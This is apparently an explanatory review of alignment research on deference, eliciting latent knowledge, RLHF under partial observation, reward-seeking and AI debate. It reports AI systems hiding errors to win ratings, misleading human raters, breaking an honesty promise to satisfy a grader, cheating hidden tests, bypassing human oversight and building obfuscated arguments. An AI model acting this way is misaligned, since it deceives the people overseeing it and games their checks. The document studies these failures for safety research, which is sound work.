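Designers could try to preserve deference by making an assistant less sure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a robot receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. If the designer makes the robot treat the signal as less reliable than it is, the robot has more reason to defer, but it produces less value. Average value is highest when the robot is exactly as uncertain as the evidence justifies.

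The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, since a robot that is too uncertain may be unable to choose which one to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that overconfident systems "will be difficult to correct" and underconfident ones will be ineffective. They recommend that a robot's uncertainty match the real uncertainty about what people want, but designers still have to find out whether it does. A robot with a wrong model of human mistakes can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still become far too confident. Accurate uncertainty also shrinks as the robot learns, so it doesn't preserve deference indefinitely.

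A broader prior could help more. In the first example, the robot with a standard deviation of 0.5 bypassed the human. Suppose it also assigns a 2 per cent chance that it has completely misunderstood the situation, in which case the action is worth −10. Waiting now gains about 0.09 instead of losing 0.10, because the human would probably prevent the disaster. The robot waits if that chance is above about 1.1 per cent. Milli and colleagues' results also suggest that it is better to consider too many possibilities than too few.

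But the robot keeps this protection only while it takes the extra possibility seriously. If it decides, perhaps for bad reasons, that there is no misunderstanding, it will bypass the human again. Carey adds that no computer can reason about every possible world and every possible set of values. Designers will have to use approximations, which can also contain errors. Benavoli and colleagues suggest looking for priors that favour deferring in high-stakes decisions, but leave this for future work.

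Designers can also change what the assistant gains by asking. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study an AI agent that repeatedly chooses between acting and asking, while a human chooses between trusting it and overseeing it. They prove that under certain conditions, the agent can't gain from acting alone more often if this harms the human. The conditions include a cost to asking and payoffs that tie both players' gains to a shared quantity. They treat these conditions as instructions for designers and don't assume they hold naturally.

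In one simulation, the agent's original route ran through lava, and the human could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The agent learned to ask near the lava and reached its goal without entering it. The same approach also reduced safety violations when two language models with 30 billion parameters played the agent and the human in tasks that used software tools. The approach doesn't need a fixed amount of uncertainty about human preferences, but designers still have to specify the costs and safety penalties correctly. The human in this model also can't stop an agent that chooses to act without asking.

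The remaining reply is that a well-informed assistant should sometimes override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. Milli and colleagues say that a car should let its owner take over if it is driving too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, agree that machines sometimes shouldn't comply, but add that people shouldn't always accept a refusal, because machines are sometimes wrong too.

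In these examples, an outsider can easily see who is right. On a hard question, a robot that correctly overrides a mistaken human may look exactly like one that is confidently wrong, and asking the robot how sure it is won't show which it is. Milli and colleagues want robots to eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but think they should err on the side of obedience until the robots' models of people are reliable enough.

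## What happens when human feedback can be fooled or gamed

Erring on the side of obedience protects people only if they know what is happening and ask for what they really want. All three proposals need feedback that is informed and honest, but even people who reason well may not give it. They may see too little to judge what a system did, or they may gain by misrepresenting what they want.

### What a model knows and what a person would believe

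*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and another searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge only the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake can get the same approval as a plan that stops the thief.

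To predict the video correctly, the system has to take the swap into account. Its knowledge of the swap is latent, meaning it affects the prediction but doesn't appear in it. An obvious remedy is to train an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can check its answers only in cases they understand, so they train it on those and hope it stays honest in the rest.

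Two very different reporters would do well in this training:

- A direct translator takes what the system has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

In easy cases people draw the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers. They differ only when a plan fools the camera, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

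Mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 100 of them wrong. The direct translator matches 9,900 labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000.

A weak model may be a poor human simulator because it can't predict what people would overlook. A stronger model can predict this better, and its planner can find tricks that people are less likely to notice. It also has more information about where the diamond is, so an honest report from it would be more useful. Greater capability improves both the human simulator and the honest reporter, but rewarding answers that people believe doesn't determine which one the developers get.

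More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. They look for worst cases and reject a training method if they can describe a plausible model that defeats it. They therefore show that training could produce a human simulator, but don't estimate how likely that is.

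### Hidden errors and unwanted explanations

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches when people see only part of what a system does. In their model, people compare two records of its behaviour and tend to choose the one they expect was better. RLHF then rewards the system for how good its behaviour looks. If G is the true value of what it did, and G_obs is the value a person would expect from the visible part, the person can make two kinds of error:

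- overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

Compared with the best possible policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better and people overestimate its value more. It shows *overjustification* if people underestimate its value less but its true value is lower. Lang and colleagues proved that the policy RLHF favours must show at least one of these failures if it isn't truly the best and the best policy isn't one that RLHF also favours. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, and that the same events always look the same to the person judging them.

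Their main example is an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. Suppose, with invented numbers, the installation works half the time and a success is worth 10. A failure is worth −5 if the log shows the error, and −6 if the assistant hides it, because a hidden error is harder to fix. When the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80 per cent chance that it never tried, which is worth 0.

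| What the assistant does | Rating after a success | Rating after a failure | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hides errors | 10 | −1.2 | 4.4 | 2.0 |

RLHF would teach this assistant to hide errors, and a better optimiser would learn to do so more reliably. This would be avoided only if the user believed that an empty log meant a hidden failure more than 83 per cent of the time. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of a similar case, the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where their theory predicted.

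Too much suspicion leads to overjustification. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 and normally leaves the log empty. A setting that reports success also prints pages of text, which lowers the value to 8. A user who thinks an empty log has only a 30 per cent chance of meaning success rates it 3, so the assistant learns to use the setting. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

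### When a helpful assistant hides information

An assistant in an assistance game is rewarded according to the true value of the outcome, so it has no such reason to hide failures. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the best assistant reveals them. An installation works half the time, and the user then decides whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, running the experiment would be worth −0.5 on average, so the user doesn't run it. If the assistant turns logging on, the user runs the experiment only when the installation worked, which is worth 0.5 on average.

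Emmons and colleagues then prove that an assistant with exactly the user's goals may still have reasons to hide information from the user. They call it *observation interference* when the assistant picks an action that shows the user less than another action that would otherwise have the same effects.

The assistant may do this to pass on something it knows. In one example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the user's other software. If it can't send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that any version the user chooses will work. When the assistant knows nothing that the user doesn't, it never needs to interfere.

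An assistant may also interfere with what the user sees in order to learn what the user wants. Suppose a user cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary processors, and slightly about the brand. Both computers on offer have ordinary processors, so the user's choice reveals only the preferred brand. If the assistant makes one of them look as if it has graphics processors, the choice reveals which type of processor the user prefers. The assistant can then choose better in later jobs, but the user has made this choice based on false information.

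The remaining reason is human error. A user has to choose between two settings for a command. The better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary gives only which setting is better, so its expected value is 4. With a noisily rational user whose β is 1, the results are:

| What the user reads | Chance of choosing the wrong setting | Average value |
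|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 27% when little is at stake, 0.1% when a lot is | 3.86 |
| Summary | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The summary works better because a noisily rational user makes more mistakes when the options seem close. A real user might instead choose carelessly after reading that little was at stake, or might find the manual confusing. The benefit depends on the rationality model, as it does elsewhere in assistance games.

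Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers. The user saw the first number for every product, while the assistant saw some of the second numbers and could only hide products. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, in effect making the choice itself. With a more reliable user, hiding some products passed on what the assistant knew, but hiding too many left the user's own knowledge unused. The assistant gained more from hiding products when it knew more, so an assistant that learns more than its user has a stronger reason to filter what the user sees.

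Free communication in both directions removes the first two reasons, although Emmons and colleagues expect messages to take up people's time and sometimes be misunderstood. They avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. For example, a user who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. But a user who doesn't know the policy can't tell this filter from one that hides the assistant's failures.

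### Experiments with raters and graders

The clearest early experiment with human raters is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, which Lang and colleagues cite as evidence for deceptive inflation. People had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often without being correct more often, though nobody had told them to mislead anyone. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming tasks.

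Much of today's training uses automatic graders, such as programs that run tests on a model's code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models learn to serve the grader instead of the people it stands in for. The paper calls this reward-seeking and measures it by how far a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking when the grader rewards exactly what people want, because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model then behave alike.

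The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies followed the grader, they would write code in different styles. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't imitate an example.

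The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences. When they described only one party's wishes, models assumed that the others wanted the same thing. One model, which had learned to please OpenAI's leadership, read about an invented European law on coding style and concluded that the leadership must endorse it. With opposing preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please.

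Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. Their behaviour changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader.

In a test of honesty, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

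| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the earlier version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the later one. The later version was also more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty was rewarded, so a developer who tested only under that condition would have seen an improvement.

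This is direct evidence that more training can make good behaviour depend more on the grader. It comes from one run, and mostly from coding tasks, where Højmark and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest. The strength of the trend also varied between tests. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, and researchers don't yet know which differences between the two models explain the different results.

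### Why training might favour reward-seeking

A behaviour can spread in training even if nobody rewards it directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found that such changes follow the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's attempts start with a question about what the grader will check. These attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. The average reward is 0.44, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032, and the share of attempts that start this way rises by about 7 percentage points in one round, to 27 per cent. If the success rates stay the same, the share passes 90 per cent after nine rounds. In Soubki and colleagues' experiments with language models, estimates from the equation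 closely tracked the measured changes.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to reach the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

Suppose a model practises 10,000 tasks spread evenly over 100 environments. A trick that works in only one environment has 100 chances to earn reward, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards has 10,000. Varied practice also tends to make a model more generally capable, so the same training could increase both capability and reward-seeking. This is still a prediction about training pressure. A habit of working out what the user wants would have the same 10,000 chances and earn as much, unless the grader sometimes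 rewards something else.

### People who misstate what they want

In an assistance game with one person, that person has no reason to mislead the assistant, because both players receive the person's payoff. When several people share an assistant, they can have a reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an assistant that tries to maximise some combination of everyone's payoffs, such as their sum, while each person cares only about their own.

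Suppose Asha likes a room at 21 degrees and Ben likes it at 17. Their assistant learns each person's preference and sets the heating to the average, 19. If Asha pretends to want 25 degrees, the average becomes 21, which is what she wants. Making the assistant better at inferring preferences from her behaviour doesn't solve this, because she has chosen her behaviour to mislead it. If the assistant assumes everyone exaggerates, it treats Ben unfairly when he has been honest.

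Fickinger and colleagues call a system *straightforward* if each person has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. They adapt the philosopher Allan Gibbard's theorem about voting to show that when people care much more about what the robot does later than about what happens during the demonstrations, a system without chance is straightforward only if it has just two possible results or one person decides. Systems that use chance do little better. The theorem applies when people may have any preferences at all, so it doesn't rule out other rules for choosing a single temperature. If the assistant always chose the lower of the two settings, neither Asha nor Ben could gain by lying, although Asha would always be cold.

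The researchers also showed how to manipulate a standard method of inverse reinforcement learning. Two simulated people each demonstrated a route through a small grid, and the robot inferred one reward function from both. When their goals overlapped, the second person did best by demonstrating their preferred route. When the goals conflicted, a planning program found a misleading route that served the second person better.

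Acting falsely can have a cost, though, which a false statement may not. In the heating example, suppose Asha has to show her preference by setting the temperature herself and living with it. Fickinger and colleagues write a person's total payoff as

α × value of the demonstrations + (1 − α) × value of the robot's actions

where α is the weight on the demonstrations. If Asha's discomfort grows with the square of the distance from 21 degrees, and Ben is honest, her best setting depends on how long the assistant will control the heating afterwards.

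| Days under the assistant for each day of demonstration | α | Asha's best setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 21.1 degrees |
| 1 | 0.50 | 21.8 degrees |
| 10 | 0.09 | 23.9 degrees |
| 100 | 0.01 | 24.8 degrees |

The cost keeps Asha nearly honest only if she spends at least as long demonstrating as the assistant spends in control. People usually want to spend less time demonstrating than that, and a more capable assistant needs fewer demonstrations before it takes over, so greater capability weakens this protection.

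Fickinger and colleagues propose a robot that decides at each step whether to act itself or put one of the people in control. They argue that such a system can come close to the best result for the group while giving people a reason to reveal all their preferences. But a person in control acts for themselves rather than for the group, so longer demonstrations delay the robot's benefit. Another solution, from economics, is to charge people for the effect their claims have on others, which would require Asha and Ben to agree to payments for the heating.

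### Better-informed evaluators, AI critics and rewards for outcomes

When people misjudge a system's behavior because they see too little of it, the system could account for this as it learns from their feedback. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated installation tasks. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in any of them. A version given exact information about what the user could see, and would believe as a result, found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

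In the fourth task, the feedback didn't contain enough information. A successful installation looked the same to the user whether or not the assistant had been ready to hide errors, so no amount of feedback could show which kind of success the user preferred. Where the feedback does contain enough information, Lang and colleagues proved that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values. But real people's beliefs about a complex system would be much harder to describe than a user's beliefs about a log.

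Developers could also occasionally carry out a full inspection, or let people question the system about what they can't see. The second option needs a direct translator, and Lang and colleagues still described building one as an unsolved problem in 2024. Researchers now look for some of this knowledge inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, which used a monitor of the model's internal activity. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

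An AI critic could read the whole record and tell people what they have missed. In the first installation example, a critic that never raises a false alarm must expose more than about 79 per cent of the hidden failures before hiding errors earns a lower average rating than showing them. Below that share, RLHF still teaches the assistant to hide errors, so the claim that a critic helps is a threshold claim. A stronger assistant may hide its errors better, and the critic then has to improve to stay above the threshold. CriticGPT was better than individual people at finding faults, which suggests that critics can catch some of what people miss. But developers also have to train the critic on somebody's judgement, and it could learn to raise objections that merely sound convincing.

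Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a more radical reply, rewarding results instead of approval, but something still has to measure the results. The documents in Højmark and colleagues' experiments described graders that score code by results, and the later versions of o3 followed those graders more closely. Højmark and colleagues also cite tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In those tests, the model submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests it had to pass. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

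Training a model to cheat on tests also made it seek reward more in general. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. An outcome reward that a model can cheat may therefore train it to follow the grader's preferences more, even in tasks where it can't cheat.

Better rewards can make training discourage misbehaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to predict how a behaviour will spread from how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much advantage the reward gives it. Changes to the reward accurately predicted how far misbehaviour would fall. This is encouraging for misbehaviour that developers can detect, but they cannot penalise a failure that neither people nor their graders can see, such as a fake diamond that looks real on camera.

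## Does honesty keep winning as debaters get stronger?

Debate might catch a failure like the fake diamond. If one debater says the real diamond is still in the vault, the other can explain how the thief swapped it. But the honest debater has to show where the other's argument goes wrong. On a hard question, that debater may know an answer is false but be unable to find the flaw in the argument for it.

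### One flaw in a thousand steps

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of about a thousand steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Under the halving rules, Bob has to choose the half containing the error ten times in a row before a single step remains for the judge to check. If he guesses each time, he finds the error in about one debate in a thousand. In the rest, the judge sees a correct step and sides with Alice.

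The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because an honest Alice may need a thousand correct steps to defend a true answer. A dishonest Bob can then insist that one of the steps is wrong without naming it. The judge has trouble telling this debate from one in which Alice's argument really does contain a flaw that Bob can't locate, since in both debates the step the judge checks is almost always correct. The judge would have to check 950 of the thousand steps at random to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a single flaw.

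Barnes and Christiano described these obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people about physics problems. They had already changed the rules to stop several other tricks. For example, to stop a debater from using a vague term and deciding later what it meant, they let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. They found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics problem they were studying.

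They also give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that, as far as anyone knows, is equally likely to be true or false. She then claims two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first claim is wrong and the second counts as true by logical convention. If A is true, the second claim is wrong, because F is false. So exactly one claim is wrong, and Bob has only even odds of picking it. Alice can then split each claim in two, using a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 claims, and nobody knows which one is false.

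Making both debaters stronger doesn't necessarily help Bob. He can check more claims, but Alice can find new ones just beyond what either of them can check. For example, a computer can quickly show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime without finding its factors. Alice can still claim that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be wrong, but Bob would have to make progress on factoring the number to know which, and there is no known efficient way to do that. If he gets better at factoring, Alice can choose a longer number.

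Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would fool a judge, because an honest debater could explain why factors are hard to find. The physics arguments worried them more because they looked much like honest ones. The honest arguments were long too. In one, the debaters had written out about 30 claims before covering half of the argument, and judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

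They concluded that debate can still handle some arguments too long for an unaided person. But people can trust the result only if a random search would probably have found a flaw, either because the argument is short enough or because it takes many flaws to invalidate it. Many expert judgements don't meet this condition. Years of experience may justify a physicist's 90 per cent confidence in an answer, even if the physicist can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Amplification has the same weakness, because a person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer.

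### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out every step, which can take an enormous amount of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* instead changes Bob's job from finding the flaw to estimating how likely each claim is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
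2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, both separately and in combination.
4. If these estimates imply a different probability for the original claim from the one Bob gave, Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the difference and loses if she predicted the opposite.
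5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. Once a claim is simple enough, a person judges it. Alice gains or loses depending on whether Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she predicted.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also earns a small reward at the start if her answer fits Bob's first estimate.

To see why this helps, suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten simple subclaims. Nine are true, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says his estimate is too high. She can expect to gain only if she knows something that Bob's estimates leave out. For example, if all ten subclaims were true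 and she knew it, she would gain 0.1 by saying his estimate was too low for any of them.

This creates a problem for an honest Alice whose argument depends on every step. Suppose she has a correct argument of 1,000 steps, and Bob claims that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Bob has denied her conclusion completely, but his estimate for any single step is off by only 0.001, so she can gain at most 0.001 by picking one.

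The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. For the thousand-step argument, ρ is 1,000. Suppose instead that 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. To remove the majority, Bob would have to overturn 10 of the 40, which means giving each of the 40 a 25 per cent chance of being wrong. Here ρ is 4, and Alice can gain 0.25 by picking a study that she knows is sound.

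Rewards grow by a factor of ρ from one round to the next. If Bob starts with a false estimate, he eventually has to contradict it or face the person's judgement, and Alice's gain at that point outweighs anything she lost earlier. With d as the number of rounds of splitting, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average. Against any other strategy, a suitable Bob can limit her average reward to about

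P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρᵈ⁺¹

so she can't do better by answering falsely. This limit doesn't require stability. If Alice has only an unstable argument, she may lose even when she is right, but a dishonest Alice doesn't win.

A more capable Alice can answer more subclaims, so debate could settle more questions, and Bob's protection wouldn't weaken as long as he kept pace with her. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving warned that the protection fails if Alice is a much stronger model, because she could then find arguments that Bob can't defend against. The theory therefore supports making both debaters stronger together, not just the one whose answers people want to use.

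The main theorem had to be repaired because the 2025 version defined stability incorrectly. Three additional authors found and fixed the error in a revision dated July 2026. The theorem shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof's method for constructing him needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it on questions whose answers are unknown. The bound on his effort grows with q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten.

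Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving point to claims with many independent pieces of evidence, but a judge would need a reason to believe that the pieces are independent. Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, so the paper suggests checking those by computer and using debate for the rest. Barnes wrote in the same discussion that the protocol doesn't solve her original physics examples. She thought the difficulty was always how to accept long honest arguments, since a judge could already be safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated.

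### When debaters have evidence the judge lacks

A direct test of the improvement claim would keep the judge and questions fixed, make both debaters stronger, and check whether the judge is right more often. Most experiments instead compare debate with another way of informing the judge, usually consultancy. These comparisons can show that debate is useful, but not that it works better as debaters get stronger.

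*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) traces how results have varied with the judge's access to the evidence. Many early experiments used QuALITY, a reading comprehension test with long passages. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer its questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave the debaters a source text that the judge couldn't see, and debate did better than consultancy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues tried language models as debaters in a similar setting. Human judges there reached up to 88 per cent accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

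In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weak models as judges of stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and image tasks. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate didn't consistently beat a judge that answered alone.

The contrast suggests that some of debate's early success came from debaters quoting the hidden text. A judge who reads the decisive sentence can answer correctly without following a difficult argument. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore consider a hidden text a poor stand-in for superior ability. A person overseeing a very capable AI system may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them.

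Rahman and colleagues tested debate on a subject where people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 factual claims. Copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, using reference sources, and the judges could ask them questions. The study ran 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
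|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate mainly stopped judges from giving up correct answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debate sessions, compared with 22.9 per cent of consultancy sessions. Both methods improved sceptics' accuracy, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant.

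The consultancy baseline makes debate look better than it might in practice. The researchers assigned the consultant a side to argue, which was wrong about half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that this puts consultancy at a disadvantage, because the model may have to defend an answer it would not have chosen. Rahman and colleagues also used the same debater model throughout, so their results don't show whether stronger debaters help more.

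### Stronger debaters

Khan and colleagues came closest to directly testing the claim that safety improves with capability. When they optimised debaters to be more persuasive, judges became more accurate, which is evidence that greater skill at persuasion can favour the truth. But the debaters also had a text that the judges couldn't see, so the more persuasive ones may have helped partly by choosing better evidence from it.

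Other evidence is less favourable. In the scaling study of four oversight games, the success rate of debate fell as the overseen system grew stronger. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but are also better critics. Greater capability therefore helps the honest debater only if the improvement in criticism outweighs the added difficulty.

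*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether a critic helps a weaker judge when no information is hidden from the judge. One model writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argues for it. A copy of the model acts as a critic and can agree or disagree. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is the same but has no critic. The researchers score judges with a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

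| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the judge's prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

The three pairings that gained were also the most capable. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. The smaller gpt-oss model also checked solutions less often when it had a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had worked through the solution itself 82 per cent of the time under consultancy, but 31 per cent in full debates.

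This pattern fits the idea that stronger debaters help but can't establish it. The judge changed along with the debaters, only the strongest models were given the puzzles, and the experiment had only five pairings. It also left the critic free to say what it believed, so it didn't test a determined liar against an equally strong honest opponent.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When the researchers removed the later exchanges, judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. For these tasks, one independent review was almost as good as a whole debate and used fewer resources. These debates therefore barely used the step-by-step narrowing the theory relies on.

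### Stronger and weaker judges

Carro and colleagues kept the debaters the same and changed the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Neither had any special information. Each took three turns of up to 100 words.

About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. The share of judges who picked the correct statement rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent afterwards, a statistically significant improvement. With consultancy, the share fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Judges were choosing between two statements, so 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

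The researchers also gave the debates to AI judges. With no instructions about what to believe beforehand, these judges did as follows:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
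| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Gemma, a small model with about 4 billion parameters, did worse than a coin flip after reading arguments from a much stronger model. Accuracy also fell for the two other small models, though not significantly. This supports the claim that debate needs a good enough judge. But a judge's initial accuracy doesn't show whether it is good enough, since GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 all started at about 85 per cent and their accuracy then moved in different directions.

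Combining the judgments of several humans improved accuracy. A majority vote was right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3 per cent. Discussion after the debate did not make human groups more accurate.

AI panels tended to follow the majority. In panels of three copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones, though with three judges the change wasn't statistically significant. If copies of one model share a blind spot, adding more copies won't remove it.

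Jiang and colleagues changed both the judge and the rules. They used 620 graduate- and expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to keep defending its first answer. In "disagreement resolution", the models worked together to find the point their disagreement depended on, and either could change its answer. The judges in the main comparison were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

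| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from the two models | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Picking one of the two models' answers at random would have been right 50 per cent of the time, which makes debate's apparent large improvement over the judge working alone less impressive. Debate also did worse on average than showing the judge two separate arguments. Always trusting the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time on average, slightly better than even disagreement resolution.

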